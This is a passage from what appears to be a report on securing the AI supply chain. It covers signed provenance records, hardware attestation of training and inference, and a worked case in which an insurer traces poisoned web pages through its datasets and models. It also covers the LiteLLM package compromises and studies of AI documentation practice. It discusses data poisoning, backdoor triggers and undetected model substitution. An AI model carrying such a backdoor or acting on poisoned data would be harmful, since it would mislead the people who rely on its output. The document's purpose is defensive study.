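In-toto, an open-source framework, provides a common structure for these statements. Each one names a product by its hash and describes the step that made it. For the insurer's November model, the main entries might be:

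| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Claims model, e92a |
| Inputs | Base model, 7c1e; fine-tuning dataset, b40d |
| Instructions | Training script 8 and its settings |
| Environment | Software image, 44ac |
| Builder | Insurer's training service |

If the partner has the base model, it can compute the model's hash and confirm that it matches the one in the statement. A chain of statements can also cover several steps. The cleaning script would produce dataset b40d, which is an input to training, so an investigator could follow the hashes back to the archive.

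Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets out what such a record should contain and how far to trust it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the builder's identity, instructions, parameters and dependency hashes among the record's contents. SLSA has three build levels. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates jobs from each other and prevents them from accessing the signing key, so a developer can't forge the record from inside a job.

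SLSA was designed for ordinary software, and *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reports only some early use for fine-tuning, but SLSA's levels apply fairly well to model training. An engineer who trains the claims model on a laptop and writes up the details afterwards reaches level 1 at best. A shared training service that signs its own records could reach level 2 or 3. A script might still download extra examples partway through a run, so the service should block outside connections or log what comes in.

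AIBoMGen, the training platform described earlier, backs its SBOMs with signed in-toto records. Anyone with the platform's public key can check a record's signature, or upload a dataset or model to see whether its hash matches. The platform can also recheck every file in its storage, which would reveal tampering after training.

Users of AIBoMGen have to trust the platform completely. It signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could forge a record for any model. An attacker who broke out of a training container could also interfere with the process before the platform signs the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest protecting keys in dedicated hardware and giving each organisation its own key.

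It also matters who runs the platform. If the insurer ran it, an individual engineer would find it harder to cheat, but a partner would still have to trust the insurer. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention a government consumer protection agency as a possible backer. That would give outsiders a more neutral party to trust, but the insurer would have to send its confidential letters to another organization's computers.

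### Proof from protected processors

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor where even the server's operating system can't read or change a running program's memory. The processor hashes the program's code as it loads. It can then sign that hash together with the program's output, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. This lets a verifier learn which code produced the output without trusting the company that owns the server.

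Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas for companies that train models on someone else's computers. Software on the training system hashes everything that goes in or comes out, and the training code runs inside Intel's TDX, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. Each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, and a public log stores this chain of records. Before the next step begins, a verifier compares each input with the values its producer registered. In preliminary tests that fine-tuned two small language models, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%.

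*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses SGX, an older Intel technology, to prove individual model card claims that readers would otherwise have to take on trust. A company could prove that its model scored 86% on a certain test set without showing anyone the model. This would help with the many gaps that companies leave in SBOMs to protect trade secrets. The verifier should insist on a test set that an outside body has approved, because a company could otherwise choose an easy one.

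| What Laminator attests | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Make-up of a training dataset | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | Up to 0.32% |
| Accuracy on a test set | Up to 0.35% |
| A single answer, signed by the hardware | 39% to 3,955% |
| A single answer, signed by software inside the TEE | 17% to 117% |

The last row follows from the timings that Duddu and colleagues report. The highest figure in the table is so large because it comes from a tiny model that answers in under a millisecond. The proof added only about 30 milliseconds, which would be a small delay for an assistant that takes several seconds to write a letter.

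The low figures for training need more caution. They leave out the overhead of running inside a TEE, which Spoczynski and colleagues, citing earlier research, put at under 10% for models such as Llama 2. The largest model in the Laminator tests had 14.7 million weights, and the insurer's has more than 500 times as many. The tests also used ordinary processors, whereas developers train large models on graphics processors. Some newer graphics processors have TEEs, but neither team tested them. Laminator and Atlas show that the method works, but they don't yet show how much overhead it would add for a large language model.

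Both designs assume that attackers cannot extract secrets from the hardware. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can forge proofs. Researchers have found several ways to leak secrets from TEEs, which is one reason Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to depend on TEEs. Atlas's threat model excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This is a large exclusion because Atlas is meant to protect customers from the company that owns the server, which has physical access to it.

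Somebody must also know what the attested code does, because the processor signs only the code's hash. A program that skips half the training data gets a signature just as valid as one that uses all of it. In Laminator, an outside endorser can certify which program may be used to support which claim. The insurer would have to trust that endorser or review the code.

### What every check leaves open

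Neither a simple hash nor the strongest of these checks can reveal poisoned training data. A protected processor would correctly attest that it had trained the model on dataset b40d, even though that dataset contains forged settlement letters.

The checks don't show that a model behaves well, either. A signed model can still give bad advice or follow a hidden instruction in an email. Laminator can attest a test score, which is some evidence of behaviour, but only for the cases in the test. Duddu and colleagues similarly note that an attestation can confirm that a developer used a certain privacy technique in training, but not that the developer implemented it correctly. A "signed" badge on a model's page therefore shouldn't replace the insurer's own tests.

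### Checking a rented model

The insurer never receives the files of a model it rents, so it has nothing to hash. The supplier could advertise one model and run a smaller or quantised one to save money. Spoczynski and colleagues list substituting a smaller model among the dangers of the AI supply chain.

In Laminator's proof for single answers, the supplier runs the model in a TEE and returns each reply with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the question and the answer. The insurer checks that the question and answer are its own and that the model's hash is the expected one. Duddu and colleagues reduce the overhead by using the hardware to attest once to a software key, which is then used to sign each reply. Much of the remaining overhead in their tests came from hashing the model again for every answer. A supplier with a large model would need to hash it once and keep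 it in protected memory.

The proof is most useful for models with public weights, because the insurer can download the model the supplier claims to be running and compute the expected hash itself. For a secret model, the insurer has no independent hash to compare. It can only check whether the model is the same one as last week, which is still enough to detect an unannounced change.

Mathematical proofs could avoid the need for special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data. These proofs are still very slow for machine learning. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment in which one pass through the training data took 72 seconds for a logistic regression, a far simpler model than any chatbot.

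All of these proofs need the supplier's cooperation. Without it, the insurer has to rely on its weekly test emails, which might miss a careful substitution. It can also write the exact model version into the contract and require the supplier to sign a statement of the version with each reply. An ordinary signature wouldn't prove the statement is true, but it would give the insurer evidence in a dispute. If the insurer needs to be certain which model reads its customers' medical reports, the most dependable option today is to run a downloadable model on servers it controls, where it can check the files itself.

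## How is an inventory used when a component turns out to be bad?

Hashes and signatures let the insurer confirm which model is running. If someone reports that a dataset, library or model is bad, the insurer also has to find everything that depends on it, including copies that people have forgotten. The insurer can do much of this work by searching its inventory, but only if the team recorded the right details before the report arrived.

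### Uses before an incident

The inventory sets the scope of a threat model. Without it, people tend to discuss only the AI model. The insurer's team can go through the entries and ask what would happen if an attacker changed, copied or deleted each asset. For example, somebody might notice that a single edit to the cleaning script could alter every training letter.

The inventory also helps with access rights. Suppose 14 accounts can write to the fine-tuning dataset, and its owner, the claims records manager, can explain only nine of them. The other five should lose access.

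Version numbers help the team decide which tests to repeat. If the embedding model is new, for example, the team needs to repeat the search tests even if the claims model hasn't changed. ETSI also requires teams to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, so the insurer has to repeat them every month.

An IT department may back up the databases and mail servers without knowing that the document index exists. The dependency graph shows what the insurer has to back up together. ETSI requires system operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and both developers and operators to test their recovery plans. Yet it only recommends being able to restore a known good state, which is odd because a recovery plan can't achieve much without that ability. The insurer could rehearse a recovery by restoring last month's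 assistant on an isolated machine, running its tests and timing the exercise.

### Tracing a poisoned website

Suppose the fine-tuning dataset also includes pages from a public website on repair costs, so that the assistant can recognise inflated estimates. The insurer collects new pages in the middle of each month. At the start of the next month, it saves a new version of the dataset, which keeps all the earlier pages. On 23 November 2026, the website's owner announces that intruders altered some of the site's pages between 20 August and 25 September.

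ETSI recommends recording the source address and collection time of training data because of reports like this. Searching by address finds 1,530 pages from the website, and narrowing those by collection time leaves 180.

| Collected | New pages | First dataset version | Within the reported dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 900 | August | No |
| 17 August | 240 | September | No |
| 14 September | 180 | October | Yes |
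| 12 October | 210 | November | No |

The 180 suspect pages are in both the October and November datasets. The next step is to follow the dependency graph from those datasets to everything built on them. In this graph, each item depends on the one above it:

```
Suspect web pages (180)
├── October dataset
│   ├── October claims model (retired)
│   │   └── Compressed copy
│   │       └── Partner firm's assistant
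│   └── Letter-sorting model
│       └── Letter-sorting service
└── November dataset
    └── November claims model
        └── Claims assistant
```

The search finds two datasets, four models and three services. If the insurer had checked only its claims assistant, it would have missed the other two services. A search by hash would have missed the partner's copy because compression changes the hash, so only the recorded link connects that copy to the October model.

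The poison may also have spread through the assistant's own replies. The October model went live on 5 October, and the insurer files every reply in the claims archive, which supplies letters for the next dataset. By 23 November, the archive holds seven weeks of replies from suspect models. If the altered pages taught the assistant to accept inflated estimates, some of those replies will do the same, and deleting the web pages won't remove them from the archive. The insurer can pick out the suspect models' replies only if its logs record which model version wrote each one.

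### Restoring and retraining

While the insurer investigates, it should warn the partner firm and have clerks approve every reply and sort letters by hand. It can then restore the newest version it trusts, which seems to be September's. But that version includes 240 pages collected only three days before the reported start of the attack, and the website's owner may have the date wrong. The insurer should either have those pages compared with another copy or restore August's version instead.

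The saved September state consists of the September model, prompt 29 and index 12. If the insurer changed some of its policy terms in October, restoring index 12 would give customers the old terms, so the insurer would have to combine the September model with the current index. Nobody has run that combination, so the insurer would need to test it first.

ETSI doesn't specify when a team should retrain. The decision depends mainly on the cost of training and on how well the team can test for the suspected harm. It is easy for the insurer, which trains a new model every month anyway. In December it can start again from the base model and leave out the 180 pages and the suspect replies. It shouldn't just train the November model further on clean letters, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor.

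A company that spent months training a large model can't easily start again. It should first read the suspect pages, which is possible only if it kept copies. If the intruders changed only prices, the company can test the model's answers about prices and correct them. If the pages repeat a strange phrase, the phrase may trigger a backdoor, and testers can try it on the model, whereas without the saved pages they would have to guess the trigger.

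### The cost of one missing record

The table repeats the search twice, each time with one kind of record missing.

| Result | Complete records | No collection times | No link between the letter-sorting model and its dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect pages | 180 | 420 | 180 |
| Affected datasets | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Affected models | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Affected services | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Newest version to restore | September | August | September |

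Without collection times, the insurer can still use the dates of its dataset versions. The 240 pages that first appeared in the September dataset could have been collected on any day in August, so those pages and the retired September model also become suspect. The insurer has to read more than twice as many pages and restore an older assistant.

The missing link does more harm. The search finds fewer affected models, which looks like a better result, and nothing indicates that the search is incomplete, so the letter-sorting service stays in use with a poisoned model. The insurer can guard against this by listing every model that has no recorded training data and treating each one as affected until someone has checked it.

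### Why models are hard to match to advisories

The website's owner gave the insurer an address and two dates. More often, a team has to compare its inventory with security advisories, which are public notices of known flaws. This works well for software packages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), for example, covers malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling many companies' language models through one interface. The advisory lists the registry, the package and the affected versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which a program can compare with all of the insurer's SBOMs in seconds.

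Model names are a less reliable way to identify a bad component. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an account that uploaded a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials. About five hours later, the account had changed its name and uploaded a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face didn't flag the second upload. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, but a blocklist of names made after the first upload would have missed the second.

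Models also have few identifiers that everyone uses. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for the exact hub names of 16,977 models flagged in a security database and found 3,757 of them. This method can't find programs that load a renamed or local copy. The researchers also traced flagged models to projects that publish 185 software packages, mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A company may list such an image in its inventory without knowing that it contains a model.

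Fine-tuned copies of a flagged model are also easy to miss, because the warning usually appears only on the original's page. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and only 43 of these were flagged themselves. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, had 24 fine-tuned versions. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the hub hadn't scanned most of the 24. The true number of fine-tuned copies is probably higher, since the count misses models whose publishers didn't name the base model.

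These figures don't show how many of the copies are dangerous. The flagged model that appears most often in public code, for example, is one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests.

The most basic difficulty is that a model's flaw may be a behaviour instead of a bug. If a base model approves any insurance claim that contains a certain phrase, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Its fine-tuned versions may show the behaviour strongly, weakly or not at all, so an insurer could learn little about its own model from a list of affected versions. How serious the flaw is also depends on what each system is allowed to do.

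An advisory about a model's behaviour would be more useful if it included test inputs that reproduce the problem, although publishing them would also help attackers. Until such advisories are common, the insurer should search its inventory by identifier, hash and lineage, and treat every descendant of a flagged model as suspect until tested.

### The LiteLLM compromises

The malicious LiteLLM releases in OSV's advisory appeared on PyPI on 24 March 2026. They collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. The attackers could publish them because LiteLLM's build pipeline used a compromised security scanner, Trivy, which exposed a publishing token.

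According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report of the bad LiteLLM releases came an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined them two hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in that time, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs simply took the newest version. Many of the downloads probably came from automated builds that install the same package repeatedly, which would mean that far fewer than 119,000 organisations were affected.

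LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry, and the difference affects which build logs to search. LiteLLM did tell users to check a longer period, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

| What users needed to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did we install version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8? | SBOMs and installed packages |
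| Did another package install LiteLLM for us? | Dependency graph |
| Did an automated build install it that day? | Build logs |
| Which passwords and keys could the computer reach? | List of keys and permissions |

Many users had never chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar, a security company, names MLflow and CrewAI among the tools that could install it for them. LiteLLM published scripts that search build logs for the two versions, but the scripts can't check builds whose logs no longer exist. After removing the package, users still had to replace every key that an affected computer could reach, because the attackers might already have those keys.

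Some users could find out the same day, but others still didn't know five months later. In August, the security company CloudSEK published data on more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines that may have been exposed. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, CloudSEK warned that the figures don't prove every company was compromised. SOCRadar then reported that most of these organisations had been affected earlier, probably through Trivy. A company whose keys were stolen could therefore have missed the theft if it searched its logs only for LiteLLM.

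Infostealers, a site that covers stolen credentials, adds that many of the stolen secrets contain nothing to identify their owners, so nobody could warn them. This is easy to believe, since a database password doesn't include a company name, although security companies have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. A company with a current list of the keys on its build machines could have replaced them all in March without waiting for a warning.

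Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a master key for an experimental internal tool. Staff soon noticed and removed the file containing the key, but nobody revoked the key itself. On 10 October an attacker used it to obtain a token that gave full control of LiteLLM's code repositories, and on 21 October made the official pipeline publish a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

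The pipeline also signed the release, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Checking the signature alone would therefore not have protected users. In March, users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October the official images were malicious too, including the one labelled "latest". That label points to different files over time, so a company needed the image's hash in its inventory, not just "official image, latest", to tell which files it had run.

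LiteLLM noticed the release after a little over an hour. The release was gone from PyPI by 13:23 UTC, less than two hours after publication, and the Docker images were gone by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. A user who heard the news the next morning may have been too late to prevent misuse.

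After the March attack, PyPI recommended lock files, which fix the exact version and hash of every package. It also suggested a cooldown, a setting that blocks packages published within a set period, such as the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious PyPI releases in both March and October, because they were removed within hours. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that lets those through.

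### Finding every copy before disposal

ETSI's disposal rules are partly meant to stop security problems from passing from one system to another. The insurer has the same reason to dispose of its October dataset, which contains the poisoned pages. Deleting the file in the training store would leave most of the problem in place.

| What to find | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies | Training store, engineer's test server | Delete |
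| Suppliers' copies | Foreign letters at the translation company | Ask for written confirmation of deletion |
| Backups | Nightly copies of the training store | Delete, or record the date when they expire |
| Models trained on the data | October claims model, letter-sorting model | Delete and replace |
| Copies of those models | Compressed copy at the partner firm | Require the partner to delete it |
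| Data taken from the dataset | The same 180 pages in the November dataset | Remove before the next training run |

Backups need particular care because someone may restore one years later. If the insurer's mail server failed and an engineer restored a whole backup from October, the poisoned dataset could come back with it. Some backup systems can't delete a single file. If the insurer's can't, it should note in the inventory which backups contain the dataset, so that the engineer knows to remove it after restoring one.

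When data must be deleted for privacy reasons rather than because it is poisoned, the models are the hardest part. The insurer can delete a customer's medical letter from every dataset, but a model trained on the letter may still be able to repeat parts of it. The inventory can show which models were trained on it. Somebody then has to decide whether to retrain them, restrict who can use them or accept the risk, and should record the reason.

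Investigators may need evidence that the insurer would otherwise delete. LiteLLM told affected users to preserve relevant files if their security team was investigating. The insurer could keep one encrypted copy of the October dataset that only two named investigators can access, and set a date for deleting it.

Disposal must also cover the keys and accounts that a system used. LiteLLM deleted the file that contained its master key, but the key kept working for almost five more months. When the insurer retires the letter-sorting service, it should revoke the service's access to the mail archive on the same day. Experimental tools also need inventory entries, because people often abandon them without formally shutting them down, which can leave their keys and accounts active.

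After deleting an asset, the insurer should keep its inventory entry and add the date of deletion. If a researcher reports next year that the base model contains a backdoor, the insurer will need to know which retired assistants used it and which letters they sent.

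## How far do organisations follow the guidance?

To trace a bad component, an organisation needs records made months earlier, and most organisations seem to keep only some of them. Two large studies of public models and code, a survey of practitioners and several audits of US agencies all found large gaps. These sources give only indirect evidence of how many companies follow the 2023 guidelines or the ETSI standard.

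### What public models document

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 public models on Hugging Face, out of 2,942,466, that had more than 100 downloads. The researchers used the OWASP generator to build an SBOM for AI from each model's public page, then counted which fields the tool had filled. Publishers didn't write these files, so the study measures how much information they put on their pages in a form the tool could read.

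| Field | Share of files with an entry |
|---|---|
| Name, type, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

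All the files contain the fields that the CycloneDX format requires, such as a format version and a serial number. The generator can supply these fields itself, so their presence is not evidence of good practice by the publishers. The generator also gives each file a completeness score out of 100, including 20 points for the required fields. The average score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

A file can satisfy the format and still contain very little information. For example, almost every file has a description, but only 211 have one that is more than placeholder text. If the insurer's software checked only that a supplier's file was valid and had a description, it would accept nearly all the files.

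The zeros in the table may be unreliable. Some of these publishers very likely wrote about intended use, so the generator probably failed to find the text or could not process it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. The figure for datasets is more believable, because publishers can list datasets as structured metadata that a tool can copy.

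A complete file isn't necessarily accurate. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 files by hand to confirm that they had recorded the generator's results correctly, but they didn't check whether the entries were true. A publisher who trained on five datasets and named only one would get the same credit as a publisher who named all five.

The 269 models that tied for the highest score include many quantised copies in the GGUF format. Someone who makes such a copy can reuse the original publisher's documentation, even though the weights are different. Good documentation on a model's page is therefore weak evidence about the file itself.

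Erfan and colleagues also report no results for two fields that the insurer would need in an incident: a hash of the weights and the name of the base model. A file could therefore score well and still be of little use for finding copies of a bad model.

The sample covers only about 3% of the public models on the hub, but these are the ones people download. Of these, 84% generate text, like the insurer's model. The models the study left out may well have worse documentation. The study can't show what companies record about models they keep private.

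### How developers use flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how developers use the flagged models found in their search of public code. The larger figures in the table count mentions of a model's name. Far fewer programs demonstrably load a flagged model unsafely.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models | 16,977 |
| Flagged models named in public code | 3,757 (22.1%) |
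| Repositories that name at least one | 5,040 |
| Repositories left after excluding tests and code not in Python | 817 |
| Places where code loads a flagged model without the relevant protection | 553 |

To study how developers handle these models, Nguyen and colleagues converted the code from the 817 repositories into graphs that show where each model's name goes. They then searched the graphs for recurring structures. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns, which they sorted into four groups. The code may pass the name straight to a loading function, store it in a variable first, or send it through a function the developer wrote. In the fourth group, an "if" statement controls whether the model loads.

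None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. The "if" statements only handled practical matters, such as which model to load or whether the computer already had a copy.

Some teams may still check. The search kept only the 50 most frequent structures for each software framework, so it would probably have missed checks that a few careful teams had each written in their own way. It also couldn't detect checks outside the code, such as a deployment tool that verifies signatures.

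The choice of sample matters even more, because every program in it names a flagged model, so teams that screen their models well are mostly absent. If the insurer vetted a model and loaded it from its own registry under a local name, the study would have missed it. The result describes people who use flagged models and should not be applied to developers in general.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 554 places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported flaw. The code lacked the relevant protection in 553 of them. Another 48 places explicitly allowed the model's publisher to run code on the user's computer. Some of the 553 could be safer than they look, because the researchers counted a safeguard as missing if the developer hadn't switched it on, and some library versions may apply it by default.

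The warnings can also be wrong, because scanners labelled the database automatically. False alarms may be less common than with PickleScan, since the company behind the database also publishes ModelScan, which raised none in Lan and colleagues' tests. But nobody has measured the database's false alarm rate.

Other limits make the counts too low. The researchers couldn't search private code, where most companies keep their products, and they missed programs that assemble a model's name while running. The database also doesn't cover data poisoning.

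The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether warnings deter developers. The warnings have no effect if 22% of similar models without one also appear in public code, but work fairly well if the figure is 60%. Some developers may also have added a model before anyone flagged it.

### What publishers provide and what users need

The survey by Ajibode and colleagues also helps explain why even documented facts can be hard to find. The researchers asked model publishers and users where 20 kinds of information belong, and the two groups' answers differed significantly for 16. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in the README file, while 37.7% of users expect them in the model card.

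That example is weaker than it sounds, because the model card on Hugging Face is normally the README file, so the two groups may be using different names for the same file. The result for training settings is more convincing. Two-thirds of publishers describe the settings in the README, but 42% of users look for them in a configuration file. A program can read a configuration file reliably, but it may misread or miss settings described in prose.

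Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users said they had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The most common obstacles were that information was scattered across several sites and that creators hadn't documented their base models.

When these practitioners suspect a flaw in a base model, they rely more on testing their own model's behaviour than on working out which systems depend on the base model. Testing is sensible if they know what to look for, but it doesn't help with a system that everyone has forgotten. The insurer's letter-sorting service, for example, would be tested only if somebody remembered that it used the same data.

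When asked for their top three concerns about reusing a model, only 22% of publishers and 18.9% of users chose security vulnerabilities in its weights or code. Users were more concerned about poor performance and unclear documentation.

The survey can't show how common these habits are in the industry. Only about 5% of invited users took part, and all of them came from public sites. Developers of closed commercial models may work quite differently. The answers are also self-reported, and people tend to describe their own work favourably, so the share who actually trace lineage may be lower.

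*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an earlier study by Nguyen, Le and Babar, analysed security problems that developers reported on GitHub and Hugging Face. It found that most of the discussion was about ordinary software, not models or data. Developers often settled for a workaround, such as rewording a prompt, that left the model's weakness in place.

Developers may report few problems with models and data because they pay too little attention to them, or because those parts cause fewer problems. The first explanation seems more likely, because a broken library usually produces an error message, while a poisoned dataset can go unnoticed for years. A shortage of reports about poisoned data is therefore poor evidence that poisoning is rare.

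### What AI companies say about themselves

Outsiders can check some companies' security claims more easily than others. Anyone can download a model from NVIDIA's catalogue and verify its signature. But no customer can confirm that Anthropic has restricted access to its weights as it says, and outsiders can read Google's SAIF but cannot see how closely Google's own teams follow it.

A company's admissions of failure are usually more credible than its claims of success because they go against its interests. Anthropic's accounts of the break-ins during its tests and of the alerts its reviewers dismissed show that a company with security staff and written policies can still miss a basic control.

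Anthropic's disclosures are not evidence that it is worse than its competitors, since a company that never searches its logs has nothing to disclose. METR's investigation should provide better evidence than Anthropic's own report. An insurer can apply the same reasoning to a supplier's answers to a questionnaire. An outside assessor's report that lists the accounts with access to model weights and the date of the last review is better evidence than the supplier's own statement that it restricts access, because the report shows that somebody checked.

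### Audits of US government inventories

US federal agencies must keep inventories of their AI uses, and independent auditors check some of the inventories, so the agencies are a better source of verified evidence than most companies. But the inventories only list uses, so the audits test an easier task than the one ETSI sets.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the AI uses that 20 agencies reported for the 2022 fiscal year. Only five gave comprehensive information about each use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two listed things they later decided weren't AI.

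GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks more closely at one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. The IRS reported ten AI uses in August 2022. By June 2025 its internal inventory listed 126 active uses. Its public list covered less than half of these, because 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects.

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the 126 entries. More than a quarter of the 126 didn't state the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked the status or the stage of development. The second gap is more serious, because an investigator needs to know whether a system is running but can manage without a statement of benefits.

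The missing entries were more serious. The inventory left out AI, including biometric technology, that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. It also left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Other entries were very late. Work on a system for spotting possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the system didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025. IRS policy now requires an entry as soon as a project starts. GAO found the omissions by reading documents and interviewing staff, so there may be others.

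GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one entry. The IRS had used a single entry for a tool that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code, because developers use both in the same work. GAO wanted separate entries because the tools operate independently. The insurer would benefit from GAO's approach, since a flaw in one tool may not affect the other.

A later audit found that the IRS couldn't always prove it had checked the quality of the data behind its AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that staff told the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration they had done these checks, but the auditors found testing documents for only one of the five cases they examined. Managers said they hadn't made such documentation a priority.

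The staff may well have done the checks, but without documents nobody can tell what they tested or repeat the tests when the data changes. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, but they show that a confident answer in an interview shouldn't count as verification.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a similar problem with a more sensitive system. Its inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered the project "high-impact", a category that brings extra safeguards. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

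Both agencies accepted the auditors' recommendations, and the IRS published a clearer policy in February 2026. But accepting a recommendation does not guarantee that an agency will carry it out. GAO told Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs had not yet acted on a recommendation to update its AI inventory.

### Why the gaps persist

Staff shortages explain some of the gaps. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts, because each review required a meeting with the people responsible for the system. One unit said it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. Officials decided to accept partial entries rather than risk getting none. That seems sensible for a short-staffed team, since even a name and a contact give a security team someone to call.

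Effort is a less convincing explanation for omissions that would be quick to fix. Many publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey blamed time pressure, but that is also the easiest excuse to give. Stating a licence takes seconds, yet more than a quarter of the files that Erfan and colleagues generated had no licence.

Missing tools are a better explanation for the lack of checks in code. Developers who use ordinary software packages have lock files and automatic warnings about known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues report that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or aren't mature. For example, Hugging Face advises developers to specify an exact revision of a model but doesn't enforce this. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) calls a single framework for both software integrity and AI provenance an open challenge.

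Nguyen and colleagues found 553 places in code where developers loaded files without protection, and 533 of these involved files that could run code when opened. In 272 of the 533, the developer called a function that the researchers class as having no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. As a rough estimate, new tools would help with half of the 533 cases. Making the safe setting the default would probably be more effective for the rest.

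Tools also can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. The OWASP generator works, but it still produced tens of thousands of files with no dataset listed. Some users in the survey distrust such generators, and one complained that the process crashes on unusual types of data.

Weak incentives probably explain many of the omissions that would be easy to fix. Publishers have to document the model, but strangers get the benefit. Publishers were accordingly more likely than users to expect resistance to a mandatory SPDX profile for AI (60% against 34.7%), and none of them named SBOM generators as a potential improvement. Users put little pressure on publishers. Only 8.6% of users said that choosing a model was hard, and when information is missing, users tend to run their own tests or pick another model.

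Model publishers seem to document more when they have another reason to do so. In Erfan and colleagues' data, 64.9% of models with a link to a research paper also declared a dataset, compared with 35.4% of models without one. Researchers have to describe their data to publish a paper, so copying the dataset's name to the model's page takes little extra work. Writing a paper may not be what leads them to declare a dataset, because well-funded laboratories may be more likely to do both.

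Unclear responsibility makes all of this worse. IRS officials whose tools were missing from the inventory knew about the agency's rules for AI but didn't realise that the rules covered tools from contractors. In software, the model hub's operators put a warning on the model's page, the library's maintainers offer an optional safety setting, and the developer accepts the library's defaults. Each can assume that one of the others has dealt with the risk.

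Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing the warning when someone downloads a flagged model, and asking for approval before the program continues. This is promising because many frameworks rely on the same few download functions, so changing them could reach many developers. It would also give one party a clear duty. The insurer could do something similar now by routing all downloads through an internal service that refuses flagged models. Engineers would need a quick way to appeal against false alarms, or they would soon bypass the service.

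Explicit requirements can fill gaps, but organisations tend to provide only the required information. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information. The entries still had little detail on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform.

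An agency can also fail to meet a requirement for years. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small business programmes, GAO found that the Small Business Administration hadn't consistently reported its AI uses. MeriTalk reports that the agency published no inventories for 2021 to 2024, despite a federal mandate. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses.

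## Which of these practices does the law require, and who checks?

US agencies keep inventories of their AI uses because the law requires it. Companies have no general duty to inventory their AI assets, although some regulated firms must keep a general asset inventory that includes AI. Several of the most relevant European rules don't apply until late 2027 or 2028.

| Practice | Status in December 2026 | Who checks |
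|---|---|---|
| Reporting exploited flaws in products sold in the EU | Binding since September 2026 | National authorities |
| SBOM for products sold in the EU | Binding from December 2027 | Usually the manufacturer; authorities can ask for the file |
| Documenting general-purpose models, and securing the largest | Binding in the EU since August 2025 | The EU's AI Office |
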